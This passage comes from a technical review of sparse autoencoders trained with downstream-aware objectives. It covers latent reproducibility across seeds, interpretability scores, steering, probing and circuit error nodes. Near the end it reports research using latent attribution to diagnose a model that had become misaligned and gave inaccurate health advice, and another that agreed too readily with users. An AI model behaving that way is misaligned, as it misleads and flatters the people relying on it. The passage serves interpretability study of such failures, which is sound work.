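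The SAEs that Olmo and colleagues compared were also at an early stage of training, after about 14 million tokens. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared SAEs trained on small amounts of data with a reference SAE trained on 500 million tokens. For one type of SAE on Gemma-2-2B, only 2% of latents strictly matched the reference after 5 million tokens, and 29% did after 50 million. Reconstruction was already close to the reference by then. Olmo and colleagues report no comparison between seeds, so some of the differences between their dictionaries may be due to how far training had progressed.

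### How far fine-tuning moves the latents

Karvonen measured the cosine similarity between each latent's weights before and after fine-tuning on KL divergence and MSE. He tested four SAEs, one TopK and one ReLU at each of two sizes, about 16,000 and 65,000 latents. The decoder directions changed more than the encoder rows in every SAE except the smaller ReLU one, where the encoder rows changed more.

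In most of these SAEs, fine-tuning therefore changed what the latents add to the reconstruction more than it changed what they detect. This supports the idea that the objective mostly corrects existing latents. The finding that a rank-2 update gives more than half of the benefit also supports it.

Fine-tuning could still have replaced some latents without these measurements showing it. Karvonen reports the range between the 25th and 75th percentiles, which leaves out the quarter of latents that changed most. If a few hundred latents had been replaced, they would be in that quarter.

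A fine-tuned dictionary also resembles the original partly because training starts from the original's weights. A shared starting point can make SAEs look more consistent than they are. For example, archetypal SAEs tie decoder directions to the training data to improve stability, but *Aligned Training* (2026) attributes the reported gain to the SAEs having started from the same weights.

The two explanations may therefore apply to different methods. Training from scratch with a later-layer term produced a group of latents that MSE training did not, while a short fine-tune seems mostly to adjust existing latents. Karvonen suggests that the end-to-end SAEs he trained from scratch may have learned "fundamentally different features", but also that the unshuffled training data may explain their lower benchmark scores. He did not compare the directions in these dictionaries.

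### Interpretability ratings

Braun and colleagues used automated interpretability to score about 200 latents from each SAE, testing each explanation only on text that strongly activated its latent. The table shows the average score of SAEs trained with the later-layer term minus the average score of MSE-trained SAEs.

| Layer | SAEs with similar L0 | SAEs with similar loss increase |
|---|---|---|
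| 2 | −0.01 | +0.08 |
| 6 | −0.01 | +0.10 |
| 10 | +0.03 | +0.02 |

Only the gains of 0.08 and 0.10 are statistically significant, and both come from comparisons in which the MSE-trained SAE had about twice as many active latents. The advantage disappeared when L0 was similar, so the better scores probably come from greater sparsity. This is still useful because the new objective lets a sparser SAE preserve the output equally well, but the results don't suggest that the objective makes latents more interpretable in any other way.

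Olmo and colleagues instead had three people judge whether latents had a single meaning. The raters answered "yes", "maybe" or "no" without knowing which type of SAE each latent came from. The latents came from g-SAEs, TopK SAEs and end-to-end TopK SAEs at four layers of GPT-2 small. The raters judged 384 latents, 32 per SAE, which implies 12 SAEs and matches three types at four layers, but the paper gives the total as 16.

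The raters found g-SAEs and TopK SAEs about equally interpretable and end-to-end SAEs slightly less so. With 128 latents of each type, the test rules out a large loss of interpretability but could easily miss a difference of ten percentage points in the share of "yes" answers.

As the scores for random networks showed, a good rating doesn't prove that a latent matches something the model uses.

### How reproducible are ordinary SAEs?

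If latents correspond to features of the model, independent training runs should find the same ones. How often they do depends heavily on the type of SAE and on what counts as a match.

Paulo and Belrose paired the latents of two SAEs one to one. They counted a pair as shared if the encoder and decoder directions gave the same pairing and both had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. Two TopK SAEs with about 33,000 latents on Pythia-160M shared 42% of their latents. Across nine seeds, about 35% of a typical SAE's latents appeared in none of the other SAEs. Some unshared latents had clear meanings. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, but its closest counterpart in another run responded to single characters or short fragments inside longer words.

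Other studies have found both much lower and much higher agreement. *How Pruning Reshapes Features* (2026) found matches for fewer than 4% of latents, counting two latents as a match only if each was the other's nearest neighbour and their similarity was at least 0.7. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 TopK SAEs on layer 7 of GPT-2, with 64 active latents per token. About 52% of latents reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs, and about 10% reappeared in at most 5% of them.

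Gerasimov and colleagues also found that how often latents reappear across runs depends heavily on the sparsity rule. In ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty and a similar L0, 81% of latents reappeared in nearly every run and only 0.3% in almost none, although these SAEs reconstructed activations less well than TopK SAEs.

This helps in interpreting the seed comparison by Braun and colleagues, who also used ReLU with an L1 penalty. Their MSE-trained SAEs agreed across seeds, as one would expect from this type, but their KL-only SAEs disagreed despite having the same penalty. Their comparison was also stricter than most in one respect, because the seed determined the training text as well as the initial weights. Paulo and Belrose kept the order of the data fixed, as did Gerasimov and colleagues. This probably makes runs easier to match, according to *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in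 Sparse Autoencoders* (2026).

No later study of seed stability appears to include SAEs trained on downstream effects. Gerasimov and colleagues compared five types of SAE, all trained on reconstruction. Deshpande used three seeds for the probe-based loss, but compared how well the reconstructions preserved probes, not which latents the SAEs had learned. So we don't know whether the later-layer term would still give consistent latents across seeds with TopK or on a larger model.

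### Does instability mean the latents are not the model's own?

Latents that change with the seed are hard to regard as the model's features, since the model is the same in every run. But a low match rate between seeds has at least two more favourable explanations.

Different sets of latents may describe the same part of activation space. Gerasimov and colleagues found that their unstable latents rarely reappeared individually but together covered much the same subspace in every run. They reproduced this in artificial data by placing 20 of 100 known features in a single plane. The SAEs found the other 80 features reliably but found different mixtures of the 20 from run to run, so a researcher could trust the plane but not the individual latents in it.

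KL-only training gives latent directions another kind of freedom, because its loss doesn't penalize errors that leave the output unchanged. Suppose only the first of two directions affects the model's output. Latents pointing along (1, 2) and (1, −2) would then have the same effect on the output, but their cosine similarity would be −0.6. Two KL-only SAEs could therefore have latents with very different directions but the same effects. Braun and colleagues compared only directions, so their results can't show how much of the disagreement comes from such latents.

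Comparing the latents' effects would help show whether the features changed. In *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, Li (2026) removed a latent from the activations of an image model, did the same with its closest match from an SAE trained with another seed, and compared the changes in the model's output. A pair passed if the difference between the two changes was at most half as large as the first change. Between 12% and 70% of pairs passed, depending on the model, the layer and the size of the SAE. None passed when Li shuffled the matches.

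Similar directions were not enough to pass this test. In Li's preliminary experiment, the rule that best predicted success required a decoder similarity of at least 0.96 (an angle of at most about 16 degrees) and similar encoder rows. The common threshold of 0.7 allows angles up to about 46 degrees. Li tested only SAEs trained on reconstruction, but the same test could show whether KL-only SAEs from different seeds contain latents with equivalent effects. It could also show whether the unmatched latents that Braun and colleagues found with the later-layer term do anything that MSE-trained latents don't.

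Stability alone doesn't show that the model uses a latent either. SAEs can learn latents for a direction in every run because it varies a lot in the data, even if it doesn't affect the model's output. Training changes unrelated to the model's output can also raise stability, as *Aligned Training* did for both ReLU and TopK SAEs.

But stability also depends on the model's training, not only on the text. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, few latents reappeared reliably. In the trained model, removing stable latents harmed predictions much more than removing four times as many unstable ones. The latents that MSE training reliably finds therefore include many that matter to the output, which limits how much a downstream-aware objective could add.

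Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is best seen as a useful way to divide up activation space, not as a complete list of the features a model uses. Their conclusion applies even more strongly to KL-only SAEs, because their latents depend more on the seed than those of comparable MSE-trained SAEs. SAEs trained with the later-layer term have latents that are reproducible enough to study individually, at least in GPT-2 small.

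## Are the features more useful for steering, probing and circuit analysis?

Researchers use SAE latents to change a model's behaviour, detect what it represents, and trace how it reaches an answer. A dictionary can get better for one of these uses and worse for another, as has happened with several downstream-aware objectives.

### Steering towards a latent's own tokens

Olmo and colleagues steered GPT-2 small with the decoder directions of individual latents. On average, g-SAE latents raised the probability of their associated tokens more than five times as much as TopK latents did.

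To find the tokens associated with a latent, they multiplied its decoder direction by the model's output matrix, as if there were no layers in between, and took the tokens with the highest resulting logits. Then they scaled the direction to a fixed length, added it to real activations, ran the later layers, and summed the changes in those tokens' probabilities. The g-SAE latents also raised the probabilities of other tokens less than latents from the other SAEs did.

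One example compares the latents for AI in a g-SAE and a TopK SAE at layer 5 of GPT-2 small, adding each direction at a length of 100. The g-SAE latent moved the output more strongly towards AI-related tokens. But tokens outside its top ten still gained 0.73 in total probability, compared with 0.90 for the TopK latent. If these totals count only increases, the top ten tokens gained at most 0.27 for the g-SAE latent and 0.10 for the TopK latent. The added vectors were also very large, since two real activations near this point in the model are only about 82 apart on average, according to Lee and Heimersheim.

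The measure gives high scores to latents whose directions resemble the output vectors of particular tokens. A latent for "this text is in French" might work by changing what later layers do, without its direction resembling the output vector of any French word. It would then score close to zero even if it made the model write French. The g-SAE's selection rule may favour latents whose directions do resemble output vectors, because part of every activation passes unchanged to the output layer, where such a direction has an immediate effect on the loss. Some of the fivefold difference could therefore come from this preference.

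Making a few tokens more likely also may not have the intended effect on the full text. Xiao and Wilson found directions that shifted next-token predictions as intended but made the generated text less positive. Olmo and colleagues acknowledge that they tested steering only at the token level.

The g-SAE's average gain seems to come from having fewer weak latents. At layer 7, Olmo and colleagues tested 1,000 latents from each SAE on ten texts each. The strongest latents in the g-SAE and the TopK SAE were about equally effective, but the g-SAE had fewer latents with almost no effect on their tokens. Olmo and colleagues take this as a sign that training had not produced latents with unnaturally high influence, which would have been a case of Goodhart's law. Because the strongest latents are similarly effective, a researcher who can find them in a TopK SAE may gain little by switching to a g-SAE.

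### End-to-end latents have less influence

Lee and Heimersheim measured influence without choosing any tokens. They added decoder directions to activations before layer 6 of GPT-2 small and recorded the KL divergence from the original output, averaged over about two million tokens. For each text, they used the decoder direction of a working latent that was not active in it. They compared three of Braun and colleagues' SAEs, with L0 between 27.5 and 31.4.

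Latents from the KL-only SAE had the least effect. Latents from the SAE with a later-layer term had less effect than MSE-trained latents when the added vector was short, but the difference shrank as the vector got longer. This was surprising because one would expect training on the output to find the directions that affect it most.

Lee and Heimersheim explain that the KL-only latents are more isotropic, and the model responds less to isotropic directions. The KL-only loss allows the latents to use directions that the model rarely uses. Lee and Heimersheim don't know how far this explanation applies to the SAE with the later-layer term.

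The comparison may be unfair to end-to-end training because it holds L0 fixed. For all three types of SAE, latents from sparser SAEs had more influence. A comparison at equal fidelity would use a denser MSE-trained SAE, whose latents would have less influence, so the gap might close.

The result also disagrees with Olmo and colleagues, who measured slopes at least as steep along end-to-end latents as along TopK latents. They used TopK versions of both SAEs and measured the slope of the loss at a point, whereas Lee and Heimersheim used SAEs with an L1 penalty and measured changes over a distance. Either difference could contribute to the disagreement.

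End-to-end training moved the reconstruction errors into directions that have little effect on the model's output, but it did not make individual latents more influential. When Lee and Heimersheim lengthened the error vectors of the end-to-end SAEs without changing their direction, the KL divergence stayed low up to a length of about 50 and then rose steeply. The errors of the MSE-trained SAEs behaved much like covariance-matched random vectors.

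### Steering with the output scaling removed

Xiao and Wilson set a stricter standard for steering. They asked Qwen2.5-0.5B to pick the emotion in a text from six words, and tried to raise the probability of the correct word. They capped every method's change to the model's output at a KL divergence of 0.05 per example. Because the output layer is linear, they could also calculate the best possible intervention for each example, given the correct answer.

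Directions from SAEs trained without the output layer's gains beat the strongest alternative by 7.7% of the best possible improvement, with a 95% interval of 4.4% to 11.2%. The alternatives were a single optimised direction and eight random dictionaries. All five seeds gave a positive result. The effect is small in absolute terms. In a related test, the best possible push raised the average probability from 0.35 to 0.47, and 7.7% of that increase would be about one percentage point.

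This test compared learned directions with unlearned ones, not two ways of training an SAE. Xiao and Wilson compared SAEs trained with and without the gains. Those trained without them were worse for steering by 4.1% of the best possible improvement, although the interval of −10.7% to +0.8% includes zero. They had reconstructed the logits slightly better, but this didn't improve steering.

Their other steering tests were null or negative:

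- In the bargaining game, the selected directions were almost the same as directly raising the logit of the target action, so the SAE added little.
- In a stricter bargaining test, the best learned direction beat the strongest control by 2.4% of the best possible improvement, short of the 5% they had required in advance.
- In Goofspiel, learned directions raised the average bid on valuable cards by 0.03 to 0.06, while the best random dictionaries raised it by 0.05 to 0.10.
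- In two tests of making generated text more positive or negative, the differences from random dictionaries were +0.014 and −0.003, and both intervals included zero.

Part of the problem in the first text-generation test was that the selected latents were active at only 3.5% of positions in the generated text, compared with 26.4% for the random control, even though their rates had matched on the selection data. Without the random dictionaries, the increase in Goofspiel would have looked like a success. Olmo and colleagues report no such control for their fivefold gain over TopK.

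### What the SAEBench tests measure

Several tests in SAEBench ask whether an SAE has separate latents for separate concepts:

- Sparse probing measures how well one latent, or a few, can predict a labelled concept.
- Spurious correlation removal and targeted probe perturbation are the two removal tests from the whitening experiments. The first checks whether removing latents erases a misleading cue from a classifier, and the second whether it affects only one class.
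- RAVEL changes one fact about something, such as the country a city is in, and checks that related facts, such as the language spoken there, stay the same in the model's answers.
- Feature absorption looks for gaps in general latents. A latent for words starting with S might stay inactive on "short" because a more specific latent for "short" has taken over.

Karvonen fine-tuned existing SAEs for Gemma-2-2B on a mixture of KL divergence and MSE for 15 million tokens. The model's loss fell for both types of SAE, but the benchmark scores moved in different directions:

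| Test | ReLU SAEs | TopK SAEs |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing | Much better | Little consistent change |
| RAVEL | Much better | Worse |
| Spurious correlation removal | Worse | Better |
| Targeted probe perturbation | Worse | Better |

The changes were smaller for TopK SAEs, which also got worse at unlearning, a test of whether removing latents can make a model lose specific knowledge. Two of the tests depend on how many latents are removed, so Karvonen tried several numbers and kept the best result for each SAE. This increased the gains for TopK SAEs, especially in the wider dictionaries, but ReLU SAEs still got worse.

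Karvonen suggests that ReLU SAEs had more room to improve because their reconstructions start out worse and the L1 penalty shrinks their latents and may lead them to learn less faithful features. This could explain the larger gains in probing and RAVEL, but not why the same SAEs got worse on the other two tests. Some of the smaller changes could be noise, since Chanin found that most of these metrics don't reliably distinguish similar SAEs.

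### Lower scores after full end-to-end training

Karvonen trained some SAEs on the combined loss from the start. Their cross-entropy was similar to that of the fine-tuned SAEs, but they scored notably lower on RAVEL, feature absorption, spurious correlation removal and targeted probe perturbation. Two SAEs can therefore preserve the model's output about equally well but differ considerably in how cleanly they separate concepts.

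One suggested cause of the gap is the lack of shuffling in end-to-end training. The MSE-trained SAEs in this comparison used the same unshuffled data in the same order, so the lack of shuffling can explain the gap only if it harms training on KL divergence more than training on MSE. That is possible, and the fine-tuned SAEs in the same experiment also lost a little on two of the tests.

Karvonen also raises the possibility that the benchmarks favour neatly separated concepts while the model's own representations are more entangled. End-to-end SAEs might then score lower because they are more faithful to the model. That is a reasonable explanation for a low score on sparse probing, where people choose the concepts in advance. It is a weaker explanation for a low score on RAVEL, which changes latents and checks the model's answers. An SAE that captured the variables the model uses should make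 it easier to change one fact without disturbing another.

### Preserved probes without cleaner concepts

The probe-based loss of the decoder-preserving SAE (DPSAE) reduced the distortion of random probes by about 11% on GPT-2 small. Deshpande then tested whether the benefit extended to the model's behaviour and real concepts.

On 2,048 passages of ordinary web text, the KL divergence was 0.9% to 2.6% lower with a DPSAE in place than with its MSE-trained counterpart. Deshpande had set out to show only that it would be no more than 1% higher, and all three pairs met that goal.

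The result was different for indirect-object identification, a standard task in interpretability research, in which the model must complete prompts such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". GPT-2 small answered 99.7% of Deshpande's 2,048 prompts correctly. Accuracy was 0.9, 1.5 and 2.4 percentage points lower with the DPSAEs than with their partners. The DPSAEs also preserved the difference between the two names' logits less accurately in all three pairs. An average over ordinary text can evidently miss damage to a specific computation.

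Deshpande also tested 113 labelled properties, grouped into 60 families, on a pair of SAEs for Pythia-160M. Probes limited to five latents had an AUROC 0.004 lower with the DPSAE. The DPSAE scored lower with all ten random seeds used to fit the probes, but 29 of the 60 families improved, so the result is close to a tie. Because the test used only one pair of SAEs, the small deficit may not hold for the method in general.

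Probes given the whole reconstruction, or all the latents, also did about equally well with both SAEs, which was less expected. On this model and layer, the new loss had reduced distortion by about 9% for random targets, but this did not improve detection of real properties. One reason is that random targets are a weak substitute for real ones. Another may be that a probe with enough training examples can make up for small distortions.

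### A raw coordinate can beat a trained latent

None of these comparisons tests whether detection requires an SAE at all. Xiao and Wilson tested this on emotions, news topics and film reviews, using the SAEs from their reconstruction tests on three small language models. For each class, they used 600 texts to choose the latent that best separated that class from the others, then measured its AUROC on 1,200 new texts. They did the same with the raw coordinates of the unscaled space, which involve no SAE training.

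The best raw coordinates outperformed the latents in all 18 settings, by between 0.0002 and 0.18. There were about as many SAE latents as raw coordinates to choose from, so the raw method had no real advantage in the number of candidates. Removing the gains made little difference to the trained latents. In the 12 settings on the two models that Xiao and Wilson had reserved for this test, removing them helped by more than 0.01 in two, hurt by more than 0.01 in two, and had a smaller effect in the other eight.

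However, AUROC is a hard test for sparse latents. Suppose a latent is active on 60% of angry texts and on no others. It never gives a false alarm, but it can't rank the remaining 40% of angry texts above the rest, because they all have a value of zero. Its AUROC is

0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8

A raw coordinate has a different value for nearly every text, so ties don't lower its score. A researcher might still prefer the latent, because its activity is easier to interpret. These SAEs and their training set were small, so the result may not apply to large dictionaries. But it does suggest that anyone who wants a detector should try a simple direction first.

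### The error node in a circuit

A circuit is a small part of a model's computation that accounts for its behaviour on one task. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024) builds circuits out of SAE latents, for tasks such as choosing a verb form that agrees with its subject. The method uses attribution to estimate each latent's effect on the answer and keeps the most influential latents.

The latents don't add up exactly to the activation, so the method also needs an error node, which contains the reconstruction error. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) describes how this works. At each layer with an SAE, the activation becomes

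x = x̂ + e

where e is computed on the original prompt and then held fixed. Since x̂ + e is the original activation, adding the SAEs leaves the model's output unchanged. The researcher can then alter the latents inside x̂ and observe what happens.

The node is a single unexplained vector that can contain any number of missing features, and Karvonen points out that it is often among the most important contributors to the answer. Because the node is held fixed, the missing features can't respond when the researcher changes an earlier latent. They keep pushing the model towards the original answer, so the change may appear to have less effect than it should.

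Error nodes also complicate comparisons between SAE latents and other units, such as neurons. *Sparse Feature Circuits* notes that error nodes are too coarse to compare fairly with individual neurons, so it also reports how well circuits work without them. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) compares circuits made from neurons with circuits made from SAE latents, and includes the error node in an SAE circuit if its attribution is high enough. An SAE circuit can then look small because a few error nodes account for much of the circuit's effect.

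Downstream-aware training should help with circuit analysis. If g is the gradient of the task score and e is the SAE's reconstruction error, removing the error node changes the score by about −g·e. Apart from the choice of score, this is the unexplained attribution that Anthropic proposed penalising during training. An SAE whose errors affect the output less should have less of the score attributed to its error node. Karvonen expects fine-tuning on KL divergence to improve circuit analysis for this reason.

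But the argument has two gaps. First, a lower average KL divergence doesn't guarantee a smaller error on a particular task. Circuit studies often measure the difference between two logits, such as those of the two names in indirect-object identification, and the DPSAEs preserved this difference less well despite their lower average KL divergence. Second, the error can have large effects on intermediate steps even if those effects cancel out before the output. The KL-only SAEs of Braun and colleagues preserved GPT-2's predictions but changed its later activations considerably, so tracing those steps with them would be risky, though the later-layer term reduces this risk.

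### The closest direct tests

No published study appears to compare circuits built from end-to-end SAEs with circuits built from ordinary ones. Karvonen did not test circuits. Fillingham and colleagues tested how many connections Jacobian SAEs need, but only within the MLPs of a very small model.

The closest evidence on end-to-end training comes from Bushnaq and colleagues, who trained transcoders to replace the MLPs of a small language model. They trained the transcoders on the KL divergence at the output and evaluated them in three ways: replacing one MLP at a time, replacing all of them while giving each transcoder the original model's activations, and replacing all of them while letting errors build up from layer to layer. Transcoders that reproduced each MLP's computation would do about equally well in all three. The end-to-end transcoders were less robust to these changes than a method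 that splits up the model's weights. Tracing a circuit also puts the model into states that did not occur in training, so this weakness is a concern for circuit analysis.

The bridging terms in *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* address the same weakness. Training without them left the activation error very low but raised the KL divergence when transcoders replaced some of the model's layers, especially the last ones. Matching the activations closely was therefore not enough to make the transcoders work with the original layers, and adding downstream terms to the loss helped. This supports downstream-aware training, provided the loss covers the ways people will later use the dictionary.

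### Choosing latents after training

A researcher can also train an SAE on MSE as usual, then use gradients to find the latents that matter for a given behaviour. The GradSAE method from *Beyond Input Activations* scores each latent by its attribution to the model's answer, averaged over the prompt.

The test used questions about short passages, which Gemma 2 9B had answered correctly. Removing the highest-scoring latents from an ordinary SAE at layer 9 left these percentages of answers exactly right:

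| Latents removed | Chosen by activation alone | Chosen by GradSAE |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.8% | 80.5% |
| 10 | 91.8% | 51.2% |
| About 51 (half of those active) | 53.4% | 30.6% |

Removing the lowest-scoring half of the latents left about 98% of answers correct, whether they were ranked by activation alone or by GradSAE. At layer 31, removing the top half left 69.5% of answers correct when ranked by activation alone, but 6.5% when ranked by GradSAE. On average, only 18% of the top half by activation were also in the top half by GradSAE. So the most active latents are often not the most influential, and gradients can identify the influential ones without any change to the SAE.

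Steering was much harder. The researchers replaced the top latents for one question with those for another question about the same passage, to try to make the model answer the second question. This worked in at most 8.0% of cases with GradSAE and 4.6% with selection by activation. Evidently, inserting the latents that an answer depends on is usually not enough to produce that answer.

In *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025) had more success with a broader change in behaviour. They studied an OpenAI model that had learned to give inaccurate health information and had become misaligned in other ways. They sampled 35 pairs of good and bad answers to the same prompts and estimated how much each latent contributed to the bad answer compared with the good one. Then they steered with the top 100 latents and had GPT-5 grade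 the results.

For comparison, they chose another 100 latents whose activations differed most between the misaligned model and a normal one. The set chosen by attribution contained more latents that could steer towards or away from misalignment, and its average effect was larger. The same was true in a second study, of a model that agreed too readily with users' beliefs. One latent ranked first in both studies and also had the strongest steering effect, raising misalignment by 53% and undesirable agreement by 40%. GPT-5 looked at the texts that activated it most and described it as responding to long political arguments. Steering with it produced provocative and aggressive text.

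*SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025) gives each latent one score for what activates it and another, the output score, for what it does, because the two often differ. In one example, a latent that responded strongly to the word "primary" was useless for steering because, at high strength, it made the model repeat "school". Steering with latents that had a high output score produced more fluent and relevant text, and calculating the score takes only one forward pass per latent.

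Dupre la Tour and Mossing also distinguish attribution from the gradient alone. The gradient finds latents that could cause an answer if someone activated them, which is useful for steering. Attribution also requires the latent to be active, so it is better for finding what did cause the answer. Both rely on the slope at one point, so they can fail on an activation plateau. The steering tests check for this because they measure the real effect.

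Selection after training has practical advantages over a new objective. It works with existing SAEs. It also lets a researcher target one behaviour, whereas the losses in earlier sections average over ordinary text, where a latent for a rare kind of misconduct hardly affects the output. Selecting after training also keeps the latents' effects available as an independent check.

However, ranking latents one by one has limits. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) found that choosing the latents with the highest statistical scores was not the best approach for steering. Latents with directions similar to that of a probe for the behaviour were often about as effective, probably because the SAE had split one feature among them. If the dictionary lacks a feature, its effect is attributed to the error node, so a large attribution there for a given behaviour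 is a reason to try a different training objective.
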